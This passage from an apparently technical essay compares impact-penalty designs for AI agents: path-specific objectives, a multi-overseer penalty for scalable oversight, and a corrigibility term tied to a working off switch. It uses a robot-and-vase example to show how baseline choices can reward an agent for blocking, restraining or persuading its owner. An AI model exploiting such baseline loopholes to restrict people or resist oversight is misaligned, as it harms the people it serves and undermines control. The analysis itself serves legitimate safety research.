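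Farquhar and colleagues allow the default for the delicate part to be its current value, which resembles an initial-state baseline. An agent with an initial-state penalty can raise its score by holding the world in place. The path-specific objective instead fixes the value inside the calculation, so nothing the agent does to the real person can improve its score.

In the vase example, the designer has to choose carefully what to mark as delicate. If the designer marks the vase's position, the robot gains nothing by blocking the owner, but it also loses nothing by breaking the vase. If the designer marks the owner's decisions, the robot gains nothing by persuading her to throw the vase out or not to give it away, which removes both incentives in Turner's trade-off. But the robot could still grip the vase without changing her decision, and an initial-state penalty would reward it for doing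 so. The designer would therefore need both an inaction baseline for the vase and a path-specific objective for her decisions.

The method also doesn't forbid anything. Suppose there is room to pass the person on the short path, but an agent moving at full speed would knock him into the river. The calculation assumes that he stays where he is, so the agent loses nothing by knocking him in. Although the agent has no reason to use him as a means, it also has no reason to avoid hurting him by accident.

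Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In a simulated recommendation service, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Designers also need a causal model of the setting and must make a moral choice about what counts as delicate.

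### Two recent penalties

Attainable utility has more recent descendants, and two of them show how much depends on the reference point. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one to let several weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent. Each overseer i gives a score qᵢ(s, a) to every action a that the agent might take in state s. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

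where a₀ is a baseline action in the same state. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ · Δ, where λ plays the same role as β. This is a stepwise comparison, but the scores can come from a language model, a safety rule or anything else that produces a number.

The agent breaks ties in favor of the baseline action, so if blocking the owner and doing nothing score exactly the same, it does nothing. An overseer can score anything, so one of them could score how far an action restricts people. Suppose it gives −1 for bolting the door on the owner and 0 for doing nothing. If doing nothing is the baseline, bolting the door then incurs a penalty of λ, even if it leaves the robot's own options unchanged. This penalty comes closer to the second part of the duty than reachability does, although a task gain larger than λ would still outweigh it.

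The result depends on a₀, however. Overman and Bayati say it could be a "do nothing" option or the action that minimizes a known measure of harm. Suppose the measure counts broken vases, the only overseer gives −1 for each one, and the owner is about to smash hers. The least harmful action is to hold her arm, so that becomes the baseline, and letting her go ahead incurs a penalty of λ. With the same overseer but doing nothing as the baseline, holding her arm would incur the penalty instead.

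Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world and has only beliefs about it. The impact term is

−(1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here u₁ to u_k are auxiliary measures of the state, such as whether the off switch works. The agent's belief is b before it acts and b′ after its action and the human's reply. Nayebi treats b as the result of inaction, but defines inaction as leaving the world unchanged, so the reference point is the present state rather than what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

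Nayebi first defines the term for a single-step game in which the human can only approve the agent's action or switch the agent off, so the difference hardly matters there, but it would in a room where other people act. If one of the measures is whether the vase is in the room, then when the owner takes the vase, the measure falls from 1 to 0 and the robot loses reward under this term. The term alone would give the robot a reason to stop her, although the full design gives other terms more weight.

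That reason is much weaker than under an initial-state baseline, because the reference point is updated as the world changes. The robot is penalized for the missing vase once instead of at every later step, so at γ = 0.99 the total penalty is about a hundredth as large. A designer could remove the reason by comparing b′ with a prediction of what the owner will do if the robot does nothing.
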